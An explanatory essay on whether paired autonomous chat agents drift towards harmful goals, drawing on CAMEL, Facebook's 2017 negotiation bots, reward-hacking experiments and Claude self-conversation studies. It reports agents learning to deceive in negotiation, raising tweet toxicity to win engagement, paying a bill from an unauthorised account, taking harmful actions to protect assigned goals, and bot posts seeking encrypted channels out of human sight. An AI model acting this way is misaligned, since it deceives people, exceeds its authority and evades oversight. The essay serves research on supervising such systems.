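# Autonomous chat agents in conversation: the risk of drift towards harmful goals, and the human supervisor with a kill switch

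## What is a pair of autonomous chat agents, and what worried its builders?

A pair of autonomous chat agents is two language models that talk to each other, with no person writing either side. Developers build such pairs to work through multi-step tasks and to generate large amounts of dialogue for training other models. Some people, including some of the builders, worry that without a person taking part, a conversation might move towards harmful goals and continue for a long time before anyone notices. The usual proposal is to add a human supervisor, who watches the agents and may approve, correct, redirect or end their conversation.

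A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes a reply by repeating that step. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. The model can draw only on that text and what it learned in training, so chat software sends it the whole conversation before every reply. The text usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer that may set a role, a tone or forbidden subjects. A chat agent is a language model with a role and instructions of this kind. It writes messages and sometimes uses tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. A turn is one message by one agent.

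In ordinary use, the agent finishes its turn and nothing more happens until a person types. A short program can join two agents into an agent pair by submitting each one's message to the other as if a person had typed it. Neither model needs any modification. The exchange runs until a rule in the program ends it, the text outgrows the context window, or a person steps in.

### CAMEL: an idea, two roles and a loop

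In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) describe an early system of this type, which they built at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. They argued that chat models handled complex tasks well only while a person steered them, which takes time and knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about trading, for example, will struggle to write good prompts for a trading application. So they asked whether a second agent could do the steering.

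The person who starts a CAMEL session supplies an idea and two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a Python programmer and a stock trader. The task specifier, a separate model call with instructions to be imaginative and stay within a word limit, then makes the idea concrete. In this case it produced a bot that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a particular stock and trades on the result. The person had not mentioned social media, so a model had made a fairly large decision about the project before the conversation began.

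The stock trader becomes the "AI user", which gives instructions, and the programmer becomes the "AI assistant", which carries them out. Both ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. Their system prompts largely mirror each other. The assistant's prompt names both roles. Under it, the assistant must not swap roles or give instructions, and must answer each instruction with a specific solution and then request the next one. If it cannot carry out an instruction for physical, moral or legal reasons or for lack of ability, it must decline and explain why. Under the user's prompt, the AI user must give one instruction at a time, without asking questions, until the task is complete, and then reply only with a fixed end-of-task word.

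Li and colleagues call the technique inception prompting. People write all their prompts before the first turn, and after that the agents prompt each other. When the researchers removed the lines on message format and on declining requests from the opening prompts, GPT-4 preferred the solutions from the full prompts on 75% of tasks. This comparison measured the quality of the solutions, so it gives little evidence of whether the lines on declining requests kept anything harmful out.

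The loop itself fits in three lines. Let $M_t$ be the message history after step $t$, that is, every pair of instruction and solution from $(I_0, S_0)$ up to $(I_t, S_t)$. Let $U$ be the AI user and $A$ the AI assistant, each of them a language model with its own system prompt. Then:

$$I_{t+1} = U(M_t)$$

$$S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1})$$

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(I_{t+1}, S_{t+1})\}$$

The AI user takes the history and produces the next instruction. The AI assistant takes the same history plus that instruction and produces the next solution. The program then adds both to the history and starts again. The task is stated in the system prompts rather than in any of the three lines, which is presumably why both prompts include the sentence "Never forget our task!"

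The trading-bot conversation starts when the AI user, playing a stock trader, tells the assistant, playing a programmer, to install the Python libraries needed for sentiment analysis and stock trading ($I_0$). The assistant's solution ($S_0$) lists five libraries with the commands that install them, and ends by asking for the next request. With that pair as its history, the AI user produces $I_1$, an instruction to import the libraries, and the assistant writes the few lines of code that do so. The AI user then asks for authentication with Twitter and names the credentials as its input, although it has none. The assistant explains that "we" need a developer account, and writes code with placeholders for the real keys.

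The session continues like this for fourteen instructions, each a sensible next step from the one before. The last asks for a function that watches social media continuously and trades on what it finds, and the assistant supplies one that repeats every sixty seconds with no end. The AI user then gives the end-of-task word. But the finished code would not have worked. Its closing routine calls a function named execute_trade in two incompatible ways, once with three inputs to decide on a trade and once with seven to place it, and Python keeps only one definition under a name. A human programmer would probably have found this on the first run. These two agents could not run anything, since they only exchanged text, and the AI user had no other check to apply. (Li and colleagues also sketch an "embodied" agent that does execute code and use outside tools.)

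The pair of agents still outperformed a single model, at least by the measure Li and colleagues chose. For each of 100 tasks, GPT-4 condensed the agents' conversation into a single solution, and human judges compared it with one reply from gpt-3.5-turbo. The agent pair won 76.3% of the 453 votes, the single reply won 10.4%, and the rest were draws. The researchers concede that evaluators may prefer longer answers, and a vote on how a solution reads would not have caught the fault in the trading bot.

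### What the loop takes away

A person chatting with a model judges each answer and writes the next prompt. CAMEL gives both jobs to the AI user. Agents working alone were also taking over these jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* describes AutoGPT, a popular framework in which a person states one high-level goal and the language model plans and carries out the steps. The newsletter objects that such agents limit human oversight, and it calls them a step towards dangerous deployment even though they still planned poorly and repeated their mistakes.

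To produce conversations at scale, CAMEL used models instead of a person to supply the ideas as well. For a dataset called AI Society, models proposed 50 roles for the assistant, 50 for the user and 10 tasks for each combination, which makes 25,000 conversations. Probably no one read more than a sample of them.

Two common ways to bring a person back into the process are a human in the loop and a kill switch. With a human in the loop, the process waits at set points for a person's input or approval. A kill switch lets a person stop the agents at once from outside the conversation, whatever the agents say. A human in the loop can still approve something bad, and a kill switch does nothing until somebody decides to use it. CAMEL allows a human in the loop as an optional critic who chooses between proposed messages, and it has automatic rules for ending a conversation, but in its basic form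 no turn waits for a person.

### Harmful goals, drift and useless talk

Li and colleagues warn that existing language models are not fully tuned to be harmless, so malicious users can easily exploit them. Their supplementary material includes a demonstration called "The Bad Mind", which starts from the idea "Take control of the world". The assistant agent plays a hacker, and the user agent plays an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. The task specifier turned the idea into a plan to cause a global communications blackout and have the AGI take over in the chaos.

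The assistant complied with every instruction. If the run used the standard role prompts, as the format of its messages suggests, then the line about refusing on moral or legal grounds had no visible effect. The assistant's plans are too generic to be of much use. The AI user first asks how the AGI should seize and keep power. It then asks how to spare humanity lasting harm from the blackout, how to keep the AGI's conduct ethical, and finally how to make its decisions transparent and accountable. The conversation had moved away from the worst of its assigned aim by the time the run ended at the token limit. A single run that the researchers picked as an illustration can't show how often conversations move towards or away from harmful goals.

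The researchers also used CAMEL to generate a Misalignment dataset, which they describe in their introduction as a simulation of possible malicious applications, meant to demonstrate the risks of "an unaligned autonomous agent system". The name is a little misleading, because agents that work towards harm in a malicious application are doing what someone told them to do. ChaosGPT, one of the first uses of AutoGPT, was also following instructions. According to the Center for AI Safety, its creator instructed it to "destroy humanity"; after some web searches it settled on the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear weapon, but did nothing more harmful than tweet about it.

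In all of these cases a person assigned the harmful goal. This danger grows as models become more capable and gain access to more tools. The newsletter's point is that once such systems can do severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for it. A supervisor is a poor defence here, because the person who set the goal may be the only supervisor. A model that refuses, or a provider that cuts off access, would help.

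Drift, by contrast, is a gradual movement of the conversation away from the goal or conduct it began with, whether or not the result is harmful. People fear drift from a harmless goal to a harmful one that nobody asked for. Neither the hacker conversation nor ChaosGPT is evidence of that. To show it, a researcher would need a harmless starting task, a later harmful turn, and a full record in which no person pushed the agents there. It would also help to know whether a single agent, given the same task under ordinary supervision, would have turned harmful too. A supervisor who notices this kind of trouble can do much more about it.

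Agents can also decay into useless talk, as when CAMEL's agents kept thanking each other or saying goodbye. This counts as drift by the definition above, but it should be treated separately because it wastes money without harming anyone, and a cap on the number of messages will end it. Stories about agents "going off the rails" tend to mix all of these problems together, and the most famous story also has the wrong ending.

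### The Facebook negotiation bots of 2017

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech set out to train software to bargain in plain English. In each round, two negotiators saw the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and had to divide them. Each negotiator had a private value for every item. The values added up to ten, and the researchers chose them so that the two negotiators could not both get full marks. If the two reported different deals, both scored zero.

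The researchers first collected 5,808 negotiations between paid volunteers and trained a model to imitate them. The model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning, a method in which the software tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. The model negotiated with another copy of itself and was scored only on the value of the items it won, not on the quality of its English. When both copies were learning, their language moved away from human language.

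Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, gives an example of the shorthand, "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly that the speaker would take three and the other could have the rest. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared it at the time to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something. The researchers' paper covers the divergence in little more than a sentence. As a remedy, they froze one copy after the imitation stage, let only the other learn, and added a round of imitation on the human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement.

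The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported the adjustment in June without much alarm. Coverage became more alarmed at the end of July. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected examples, including a British tabloid that asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian broadcaster that spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Computer Weekly's *Why Facebook’s AI termination raises safety concerns* said that the researchers "had to switch off two bots that went rogue".

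The bots had not gone rogue, and there was no emergency shutdown. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, as explaining that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". Batra answered the coverage in a post on 31 July, calling it "clickbaity and irresponsible", according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017). In a passage quoted by Netimperative, he wrote that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI; if it were, every researcher who kills a job on a machine would be shutting down AI. The work went on, and Kahn reports that it produced useful results on how software learns to negotiate.

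These are the researchers' own accounts of their experiment, but the paper describes the same problem and the same fix, and it came out in June, before there was any panic to play down.

The paper does report something closer to a safety concern. The trained models sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so they could later "compromise" by giving it up. The scoring rewarded this, and Lewis and colleagues say outright that their agents learnt to deceive without anyone designing them to. "Deceive" may be too strong a word, since a pattern of offers that happens to earn points is weaker evidence of deception than a model of what the other side believes. After practising against the frozen copy, the models also often repeated the same demand in new words, which worked better on the copy than on people, who walked away. The most heavily optimised version closed a deal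 in 57.2% of its negotiations with people, compared with 76.5% for the model that only imitated them.

The 2017 bots did drift, in language and to some extent in conduct, because training was changing them as they talked. Most of today's chat agents don't change in this way. Kahn draws this contrast when discussing Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents where, in early 2026, some posts asked for encrypted channels away from human eyes. The agents there are finished models that learn nothing lasting from the exchange. In his view, they were most likely reproducing what bots say in science fiction, or what people say on Reddit when they want to move to private messages. Kahn also cites a researcher who traced the three most viral Moltbook screenshots. Two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

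Even a model that learns nothing can still respond to the text in its context window. Kahn notes that once one bot posts about robot consciousness, the post enters the context window of every bot that reads it and replies, and more posts like it follow. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale in a pair of agents like CAMEL's. The two models don't change during the conversation, but the history $M_t$ grows, so any drift must come from how they respond to that history.

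## Why might two agents drift when one supervised agent would not?

An agent pair has a second model in place of the person who supervises a single agent. If the pair goes wrong more often, either the person's absence or the second model could be responsible. Several proposed causes of drift require only that the person be absent, so they could also affect an agent like AutoGPT, which works alone with nobody watching.

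### A toy model of drift

Suppose that one number, $d_t$, measures how far a conversation has moved from its goal after turn $t$, and that each turn multiplies this distance by a constant $r$:

$$d_{t+1} = r\,d_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_t = r^t d_0$$

In a made-up example with $r = 1.05$, each turn adds 5% to the distance, which someone comparing one message with the last would probably miss. After 40 turns the distance is about seven times its starting value, since $1.05^{40} \approx 7.04$. If a person steps in after every ten turns and brings the distance back to its starting value, it never exceeds $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times that value, however long the agents run. Removing about 39% of the distance at each visit is enough to stop it from growing overall, so the person needn't eliminate it.

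With $r = 0.95$, the same 40 turns shrink the distance to about 13% of what it was, without any intervention. In this model, a pair of agents drifts further from its goal only if the multiplier $r$ exceeds one. In a real conversation, $r would presumably vary from turn to turn, and distance from the goal is not necessarily harmful.

### Long runs are risky without any drift

Suppose instead that every turn has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and that this chance is the same at turn 10,000 as at turn 1. If the turns are independent, the chance of at least one harmful turn in $n$ turns is

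$$1 - 0.999^n$$

That comes to about 4% over 40 turns and more than 99.99% over 10,000. A longer conversation has more chances to go wrong even if it doesn't drift, and this rise in the chance of at least one harmful turn is exposure. At the same made-up rate, a dataset the size of CAMEL's AI Society, with 25,000 conversations of 40 turns each, would contain about 980 conversations with at least one harmful turn.

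Reminding the agents of their goal every ten turns does nothing about exposure, because there is no gradual movement away from the goal to correct. Running fewer turns would help, as would checking each message before it takes effect. A researcher could tell drift from exposure in real data by plotting the rate of harmful turns against the turn number. The rate climbs under drift towards harm but stays flat under pure exposure. Both are consistent with long conversations containing harmful messages more often than short ones.

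The two causes can also combine. A single unlucky turn enters the history that both agents read, and if the multiplier is above one, the initial distance it creates grows.

### Recycled text

In an ordinary chat, a person writes a large share of the text. That person knows things the model doesn't and has a purpose that doesn't depend on the transcript. People also regularly correct small misunderstandings, often without thinking of it as supervision. When two agents talk to each other, a model writes every message after the opening prompts, and the next turn builds on it.

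Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, argue that this recycling can magnify small deviations. One risk they list for groups of two to five agents is "semantic drift", in which repeated paraphrasing and slightly different readings of the context lead the agents to mean different things by the same key terms. The conversation still looks continuous to a human reader. They suggest watching for signs such as more turns spent on clarification and less overlap in vocabulary from turn to turn, but they ran no experiments for this paper.

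CAMEL's trading bot is a mild example of what happens without correction, since the agents never questioned the social media plan or noticed the faulty code. Those errors persisted but did not grow. An error grows only when later turns build new mistakes on it. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) gives the example of Google's Bard assistant, which got the departure airport wrong while planning a business trip and then made up train times from that airport.

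Bard was a single agent, so this mechanism doesn't require two. A second agent with different information might even have noticed that the airport was wrong, but a copy of the same model reading the same history would have much less basis for noticing the error.

### Two agents trained to agree

Developers tune chat agents partly on people's ratings of their answers, and agreement often gets a better rating than disagreement. Bisconti and colleagues say this makes agreeableness a hidden objective, and they count sycophancy, or mirroring the other side's beliefs, among the risks of small groups. A person's own judgement limits the damage when they talk to a sycophantic model, but when two such models talk to each other, neither is likely to object.

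The closest experimental evidence comes from larger teams. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, name helpfulness between agents as one reason teams of models stray from their developers' rules. In their simulated consultancy, agents with different jobs emailed each other to write a business proposal. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and continued with those still cooperating. The agent that gathered the contributions was then less likely to turn the client down.

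When one agent in a pair refuses a request, the other has no third agent to ask. If CAMEL's assistant refuses an instruction, for example, the AI user can only rephrase it or choose a different one, so a refusal may have more effect in a pair than in a team.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups of two or three. Six models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. In one condition, each model answered alone. In the other, copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement, and then each copy gave a private final rating.

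In dilemmas that require harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, pairs rated the harm as more acceptable than lone models did. Discussion in pairs roughly doubled the odds of a rating above any given point (an estimated effect of 0.71 on a log-odds scale). Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas with less direct harm, such as flipping a switch. GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

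The difference between one agent and two is real, but agreeableness alone doesn't seem to explain it. Copies of one model start with the same spread of opinions, so if each deferred to the other, they should settle somewhere in the middle of that spread. Instead, their ratings moved in one direction. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the features that accompany this shift in human groups, such as emotional language or a focus on harm, could not explain it in the models. Some of the effect may come from the six rounds of reconsidering rather than from talking with other agents, since the lone models rated each dilemma without a discussion of that length.

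The shift was in judgements rather than actions, and many moral philosophers would defend sacrificing one person to save five. Still, a developer who tested a model only on its own would have missed the shift.

### The character that the text implies

A chat agent's system prompt describes a character, usually a helpful assistant. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose that such an agent is best understood as a model playing that character. The model produces a plausible continuation of a text, and in a dialogue with a helpful assistant, that is whatever a helpful assistant would write next.

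But the description in the prompt is short, and as the conversation goes on, new text extends or overwrites the original character. The model continues from the result. Shanahan and colleagues compare this with improvised theatre and illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A chat agent asked to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without settling on an object as a person would. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, many characters are consistent with the text at any point in a conversation, and each new message rules some out and makes others more likely.

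The characters an agent can play come from its training data, which includes a great deal of fiction. Science fiction often features an AI that attacks humans to protect itself, and Shanahan and colleagues expect a suitably prompted agent to start playing that character. They point to the version of Microsoft's Bing search engine that threatened a user with blackmail and professed love in February 2023. Users had led it, on purpose or by accident, away from the character its designers wrote.

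When two agents talk, each is led by the other's messages, and both are improvising. Suppose one agent remarks that the two of them have no say over when they are switched off. That remark fits the character of a resentful machine better than that of a helpful assistant, and a reply that picks up the theme makes the resentful character still more likely. Neither agent has a reason to change the subject, whereas a person in the second agent's place usually would. The multiplier could therefore plausibly exceed one, so that the drift grows with each exchange.

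This account also suggests that drift is more likely when the agents' roles or topic resemble science fiction. CAMEL's hacker and artificial general intelligence were stock science fiction characters from the start. Two agents that discuss being AIs are also close to that kind of story. A stock trader and a Python programmer who are importing libraries are much further from it, and should mostly stay on task. Kahn explains the posts by the many bots on Moltbook in a similar way, saying that they were reproducing science fiction and Reddit.

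There are two reasons to be cautious about this account. First, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, which are trained only to predict text. Commercial chat agents have had much more training, much of it meant to keep them in one friendly character, and a character built in by training should be harder to overwrite than one that exists only in a prompt. Second, the account can explain a polite conversation as agents staying in character and a hostile one as agents adopting a new character, so it is useful only if it predicts which conversations will turn hostile.

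### Optimisation without training

Pan shows that a model can drift much as Facebook's negotiating bots did, but without any further training, when it works in a feedback loop, where its output changes its surroundings and the changed surroundings become its next input. He calls the harmful version in-context reward hacking. Let $w_0$ be the state of the world at the start and $w_n$ the state after $n$ rounds. $R$ measures success at the stated goal and $S$ measures harmful side effects. In-context reward hacking has occurred if both have gone up:

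$$R(w_0) < R(w_n) \quad \text{and} \quad S(w_0) < S(w_n)$$

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about news stories in the style of four American news outlets. In each round it had to write a more engaging tweet than the last, and another model picked the more engaging of the two as the starting point for the next round. Over about eleven rounds, both engagement and toxicity rose, with toxicity scored by a standard classifier. In its first tweet about the deadly crowd crush in Seoul, GPT-4 gave the death toll and called for prayer. By round eleven, it blamed "FAULTY leadership" and warned readers that their city could be next.

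Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic tweets weakened the effect but did not remove it. The effect also worsened with model size across three Claude 3 models, which Pan attributes to larger models following instructions better.

In a second set of experiments, agents used tools to work through 144 simulated tasks, and the simulator sometimes returned errors. One agent had to pay 332 dollars, but the account held too little money. It tried to add funds and got another error. It then looked up the user's linked accounts and paid from a different one, which nobody had authorised. On average, the agents' violations became worse as they met more errors.

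These task results are harder to interpret than the tweets. Agents tend to look around before they act, so the later part of any run will contain more of the actions that could do harm. GPT-3.5 did commit more violations when Pan made errors more frequent, but more errors also make runs longer, and some of that increase may come from the agent having more steps in which to commit violations. The tweet experiment doesn't have this problem because each round produced one tweet, and the later tweets were more toxic than the earlier ones.

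The agents kept to their goals throughout. The tweets were meant to be engaging, and the bill did need paying. But the agents' conduct drifted, so a supervisor who only checks whether they are still working on the task would see nothing wrong.

A single agent in a feedback loop is enough to produce in-context reward hacking. A second agent can easily create that loop, since an AI user that reads each solution and asks for a better one gives much the same feedback as "write a more engaging tweet than this". Pan also had four agents compete without talking to each other, each starting from the most engaging tweet that any of them had written in the previous round, and both engagement and toxicity rose again. The models in these experiments are several generations old, and Pan warns that the simulated settings lack the richness of real ones, so the results are weak evidence of how often current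 agents would behave like this.

### Harm in defence of an assigned goal

Sometimes an agent can keep its goal only by doing harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) combines 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 such conflicts, in which the model must either carry out the harm or refuse and lose the goal. The paper tests one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on all 252.

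They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms. This gave every goal $i$ an importance score $G_i$ and every harm $j$ a severity score $H_j$. Then they presented each conflict in a few lines, asked for a one-word choice, and measured how strongly the model's probabilities favoured the harmful answer. Calling that lean $D_{ij}$, they fitted a simple sum:

$$D_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j$$

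The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe. Each goal had roughly the same effect whichever harm it was paired with, and vice versa. Adding the two effects explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fit, compared with 23% for the goals alone and 30% for the harms alone. Raising the stakes of an ordinary goal can therefore lead to harmful choices, just as a sinister goal can.

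The presentation of the conflict also made a large difference. The researchers turned 94 of the conflicts into short stories. The model chose the harm 48% of the time when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74% of the time when it had to issue a command to a tool. They then moved the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox. The model took the harmful action in 45% of runs when the relevant messages were already open and the prompt stated that this action was the only way to save the goal. The rate fell to 25% when the model had to work that out for itself, and to 3% when it also had to find the messages. The 3% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most of those agents never reached the choice, and 84% of the runs ended with neither the harm nor a refusal.

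Jaipersaud and Creager did not test pairs of agents, so applying their results to pairs is a guess. One agent might read the mailbox and tell the other that a single harmful step would save the project. Spelling out such a conflict made harm far more common in their tests, so the report might make the second agent more likely to cause harm. But the first agent could just as well point out a safe alternative.

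Another of their results bears on the role-play account. In some runs, the researchers inserted an answer into the transcript as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to act. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after an inserted harmful answer and about 3% of the time after an inserted refusal. It had not made either choice itself, but it carried on as the character in the transcript would. In a pair of agents, the harmful suggestion would come in the partner's turn instead of the model's own, where it may influence the model less.

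### What could hold a conversation in place

But there are also reasons to expect a multiplier below one. The best evidence comes from *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), which measured how far models move from a goal over eight to ten turns. At each turn, it compared the probabilities that a small open model gave to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which had the original goal in its context. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match exactly.

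One of their tests in effect paired two agents. A model played a customer with a shopping or flight-booking goal and talked to a service agent, much as CAMEL's AI user talks to its assistant. In another test, a model had to keep to three bullet points in a formal tone while the instructions to be chatty grew stronger. In both, the divergence fluctuated within a band and did not keep growing.

The toy model needs one more term to describe this. If every turn also adds a little fresh error $a$, then $d_{t+1} = a + r\,d_t$. With $r$ below one, the distance no longer shrinks to nothing. It settles at the point where the pull back cancels the new error:

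$$d^* = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.95$ and $a = 1$, for example, it settles at 20. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line of this kind to the change from each turn to the next and found stable levels. Restating the goal lowered these levels. For the smallest Llama model they tested, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 when the program repeated the goal at turns four and seven. In some runs the drift resumed after a reminder.

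This helps supervisors, since a scheduled reminder takes little effort and doesn't need a person. It is weaker evidence about harm, because Dongre and colleagues distinguish losing track of the task from departing from intended values, and they measured only the former. Ten turns is also short. In the toy model, growth by a factor of 1.05 per turn produces a 63% increase over ten turns, which noisy readings could easily hide. A fit like theirs also tends to show a pull back even where there is none, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one.

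If developers have tuned both agents towards harmless answers, training may also pull the conversation back towards them at each turn. This fits the role-play account, because a helpful assistant is also a character. CAMEL's "Bad Mind" run, which moved away from its plan to seize power, may be an example. But returning to familiar text doesn't always mean returning to the task, and two models with no task often settle on the same few topics.

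A second agent might also catch what the first gets wrong. If it stopped nine out of ten harmful turns before they took effect, a 0.1% chance of harm per turn would fall to 0.01%, and the risk over 40 turns would fall from about 4% to 0.4%. Over 10,000 turns, the risk would still be about 63%. These figures hold only if the second agent catches harm as readily as an outsider would, but a copy of the same model is likely to share some of the first agent's blind spots. Shen and colleagues report that well-behaved agents in their teams failed to correct misbehaving ones, and that adding simple review steps did not solve the problem.

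### Can aligned models fail together?

Bisconti and colleagues conclude from mechanisms like these that safety should be a property of the whole system. They argue that developers train and test models one at a time, but models that are each aligned, meaning that each behaves as its developers intend, can still fail as a group. They define an emergent systemic risk as one that tests of single models cannot reveal, that comes from the structure of the interaction, and that makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable.

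It is hard to dispute that this can happen. If a harmful job is split into harmless-looking pieces and each piece goes to a different agent, no agent has anything to refuse. Bisconti and colleagues also say that even perfect alignment of every model cannot prevent such failures when feedback and group incentives dominate. That depends on what perfect alignment includes. An agent that asked what its piece was for, and stopped if it got no good answer, would prevent many of these failures. Their list of small-group risks also includes models that behave well only when tested and models that secretly pursue their own goals. A single model can do either, so these risks don't fit the definition of an emergent risk very well.

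Shen and colleagues have measured most directly how often this happens. They based ten consultancy tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had punished. In one task, the client is a regional bank that wants to grow. The real case behind it is the lender Countrywide Financial, which grew by making discriminatory loans and paid more than 300 million dollars to settle. Either a single agent or a team of agents running on the same model wrote a proposal, and a grading model scored it from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

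With Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the team, while the team's proposals scored higher on business quality. Part of the ethics gap arose because the single agent refused more often and refusals earned full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. On a task about growing a social media platform, the single agent averaged 6.53 and the team 3.41. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from a team found the same gap in a sample of 74, although their scores agreed only moderately with the grader's.

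That is strong evidence that good behaviour in a single agent doesn't automatically carry over to a team, but weaker evidence about two agents in conversation. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the division of work, because agents with a narrow job overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task. That explanation doesn't apply to a CAMEL-style pair, where both agents read the entire history. The tasks also had a built-in conflict between profit and ethics, which most pairs won't face. The graders scored only finished proposals, so they could not tell whether a team had moved towards a bad plan turn by turn or had started with one.

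## What do two models do when left to talk without a task?

Most of the experiments so far gave the agents a task or a question. Without one, the prompt doesn't keep the conversation on a topic, and nobody has assigned a harmful goal. Any consistent change in direction must come from the models, the opening words or the loop in which the agents reply to each other, so free conversation is a good place to look for drift.

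A self-interaction is a conversation between two instances of the same model. An attractor state is a topic or style that many conversations end up in even though they began differently. The term comes from mathematics, where an attractor is a place that a changing system approaches from many starting points.

### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known case appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that accompanied the model. Researchers connected two instances of Opus 4 and let them talk, with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". They analysed the wording of 200 conversations, each 30 turns long.

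In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the two instances soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages that stood for silence. One conversation began with a polite suggestion that the two models compare how they process information and ended with an exchange of "Namaste" and stage directions for perfect stillness.

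The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts, about 96 times in each on average. Some of the other counts are less representative. For example, one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji (Anthropic notes that this is not a typo), about nine-tenths of the total across the 200 conversations, while most conversations had none.

Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and calls the result "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state". In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish say they were surprised too. Fish had tried to keep the opening prompts as neutral as possible, but basically every conversation still went the same way. Bowman had tried to steer models towards the doom-laden prophecies that people had posted from similar experiments, and got almost none. He says that prompts that steer the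 conversation elsewhere can prevent the bliss state, but if the models simply discuss a subject until they run out of things to say, they start thanking each other and end up in that state.

The bliss state can also arise without an empty prompt or a second copy of the model. Anthropic ran automated audits in which an auditor gave Opus 4 a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one. In about 13% of these interactions, Opus 4 entered the bliss state within 50 turns. In one of them, the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the model at first planned a secret network. Later it reflected on how the system had helped everyone grow beyond the need for control, and it finished with Zen-like verse. CAMEL's hacker conversation also moved away from its harmful goal, though less dramatically.

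### Other Claude models end up elsewhere

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeats the experiment across several generations of Claude. Each model had 200 conversations with itself, again of 30 turns, which all opened with a variant of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The table lists the main topics and end states and, where Anthropic's text gives it, the share of conversations.

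| Model | Most common topic | Reported end state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji sent back and forth (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
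| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, mostly about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

With 200 conversations per model, chance could easily shift a figure like 32% by six or seven points, but the differences between models are much larger. Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Emoji use differed even more, from an average of 1,306 per conversation for Opus 4.1 to 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

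The 32% for Opus 4.1 looks low next to the "most" that Anthropic reported for Opus 4 a year earlier. The models differ, but Anthropic also described the behaviour differently. In 2025 it described a general turn to cosmic themes. In 2026 it looked at how each conversation ended, and described the bliss ending as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. A conversation could easily turn to cosmic themes without ending that way.

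Anthropic found that the models all lacked direction without an outside objective. Some pairs began by inventing a small task, but they dropped it within a few turns and then either tried to end the conversation or started repeating themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks after the one for Mythos Preview, has no section on self-interaction in its table of contents.

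### Conversations that can't end

The Mythos Preview ending is the strangest of these because the models stay coherent but still can't end the conversation. In one example, two instances wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. The first promised that if another symbol came, it would leave that as the last word. The second thanked it and said it would let this be the last word instead, but the first replied with a turtle symbol.

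Much of this happens because the loop doesn't let either model skip its turn. If a model writes "I'll stop now", its partner still has to reply to that message. The models in these conversations could write about ending them, but they couldn't hang up as a person would.

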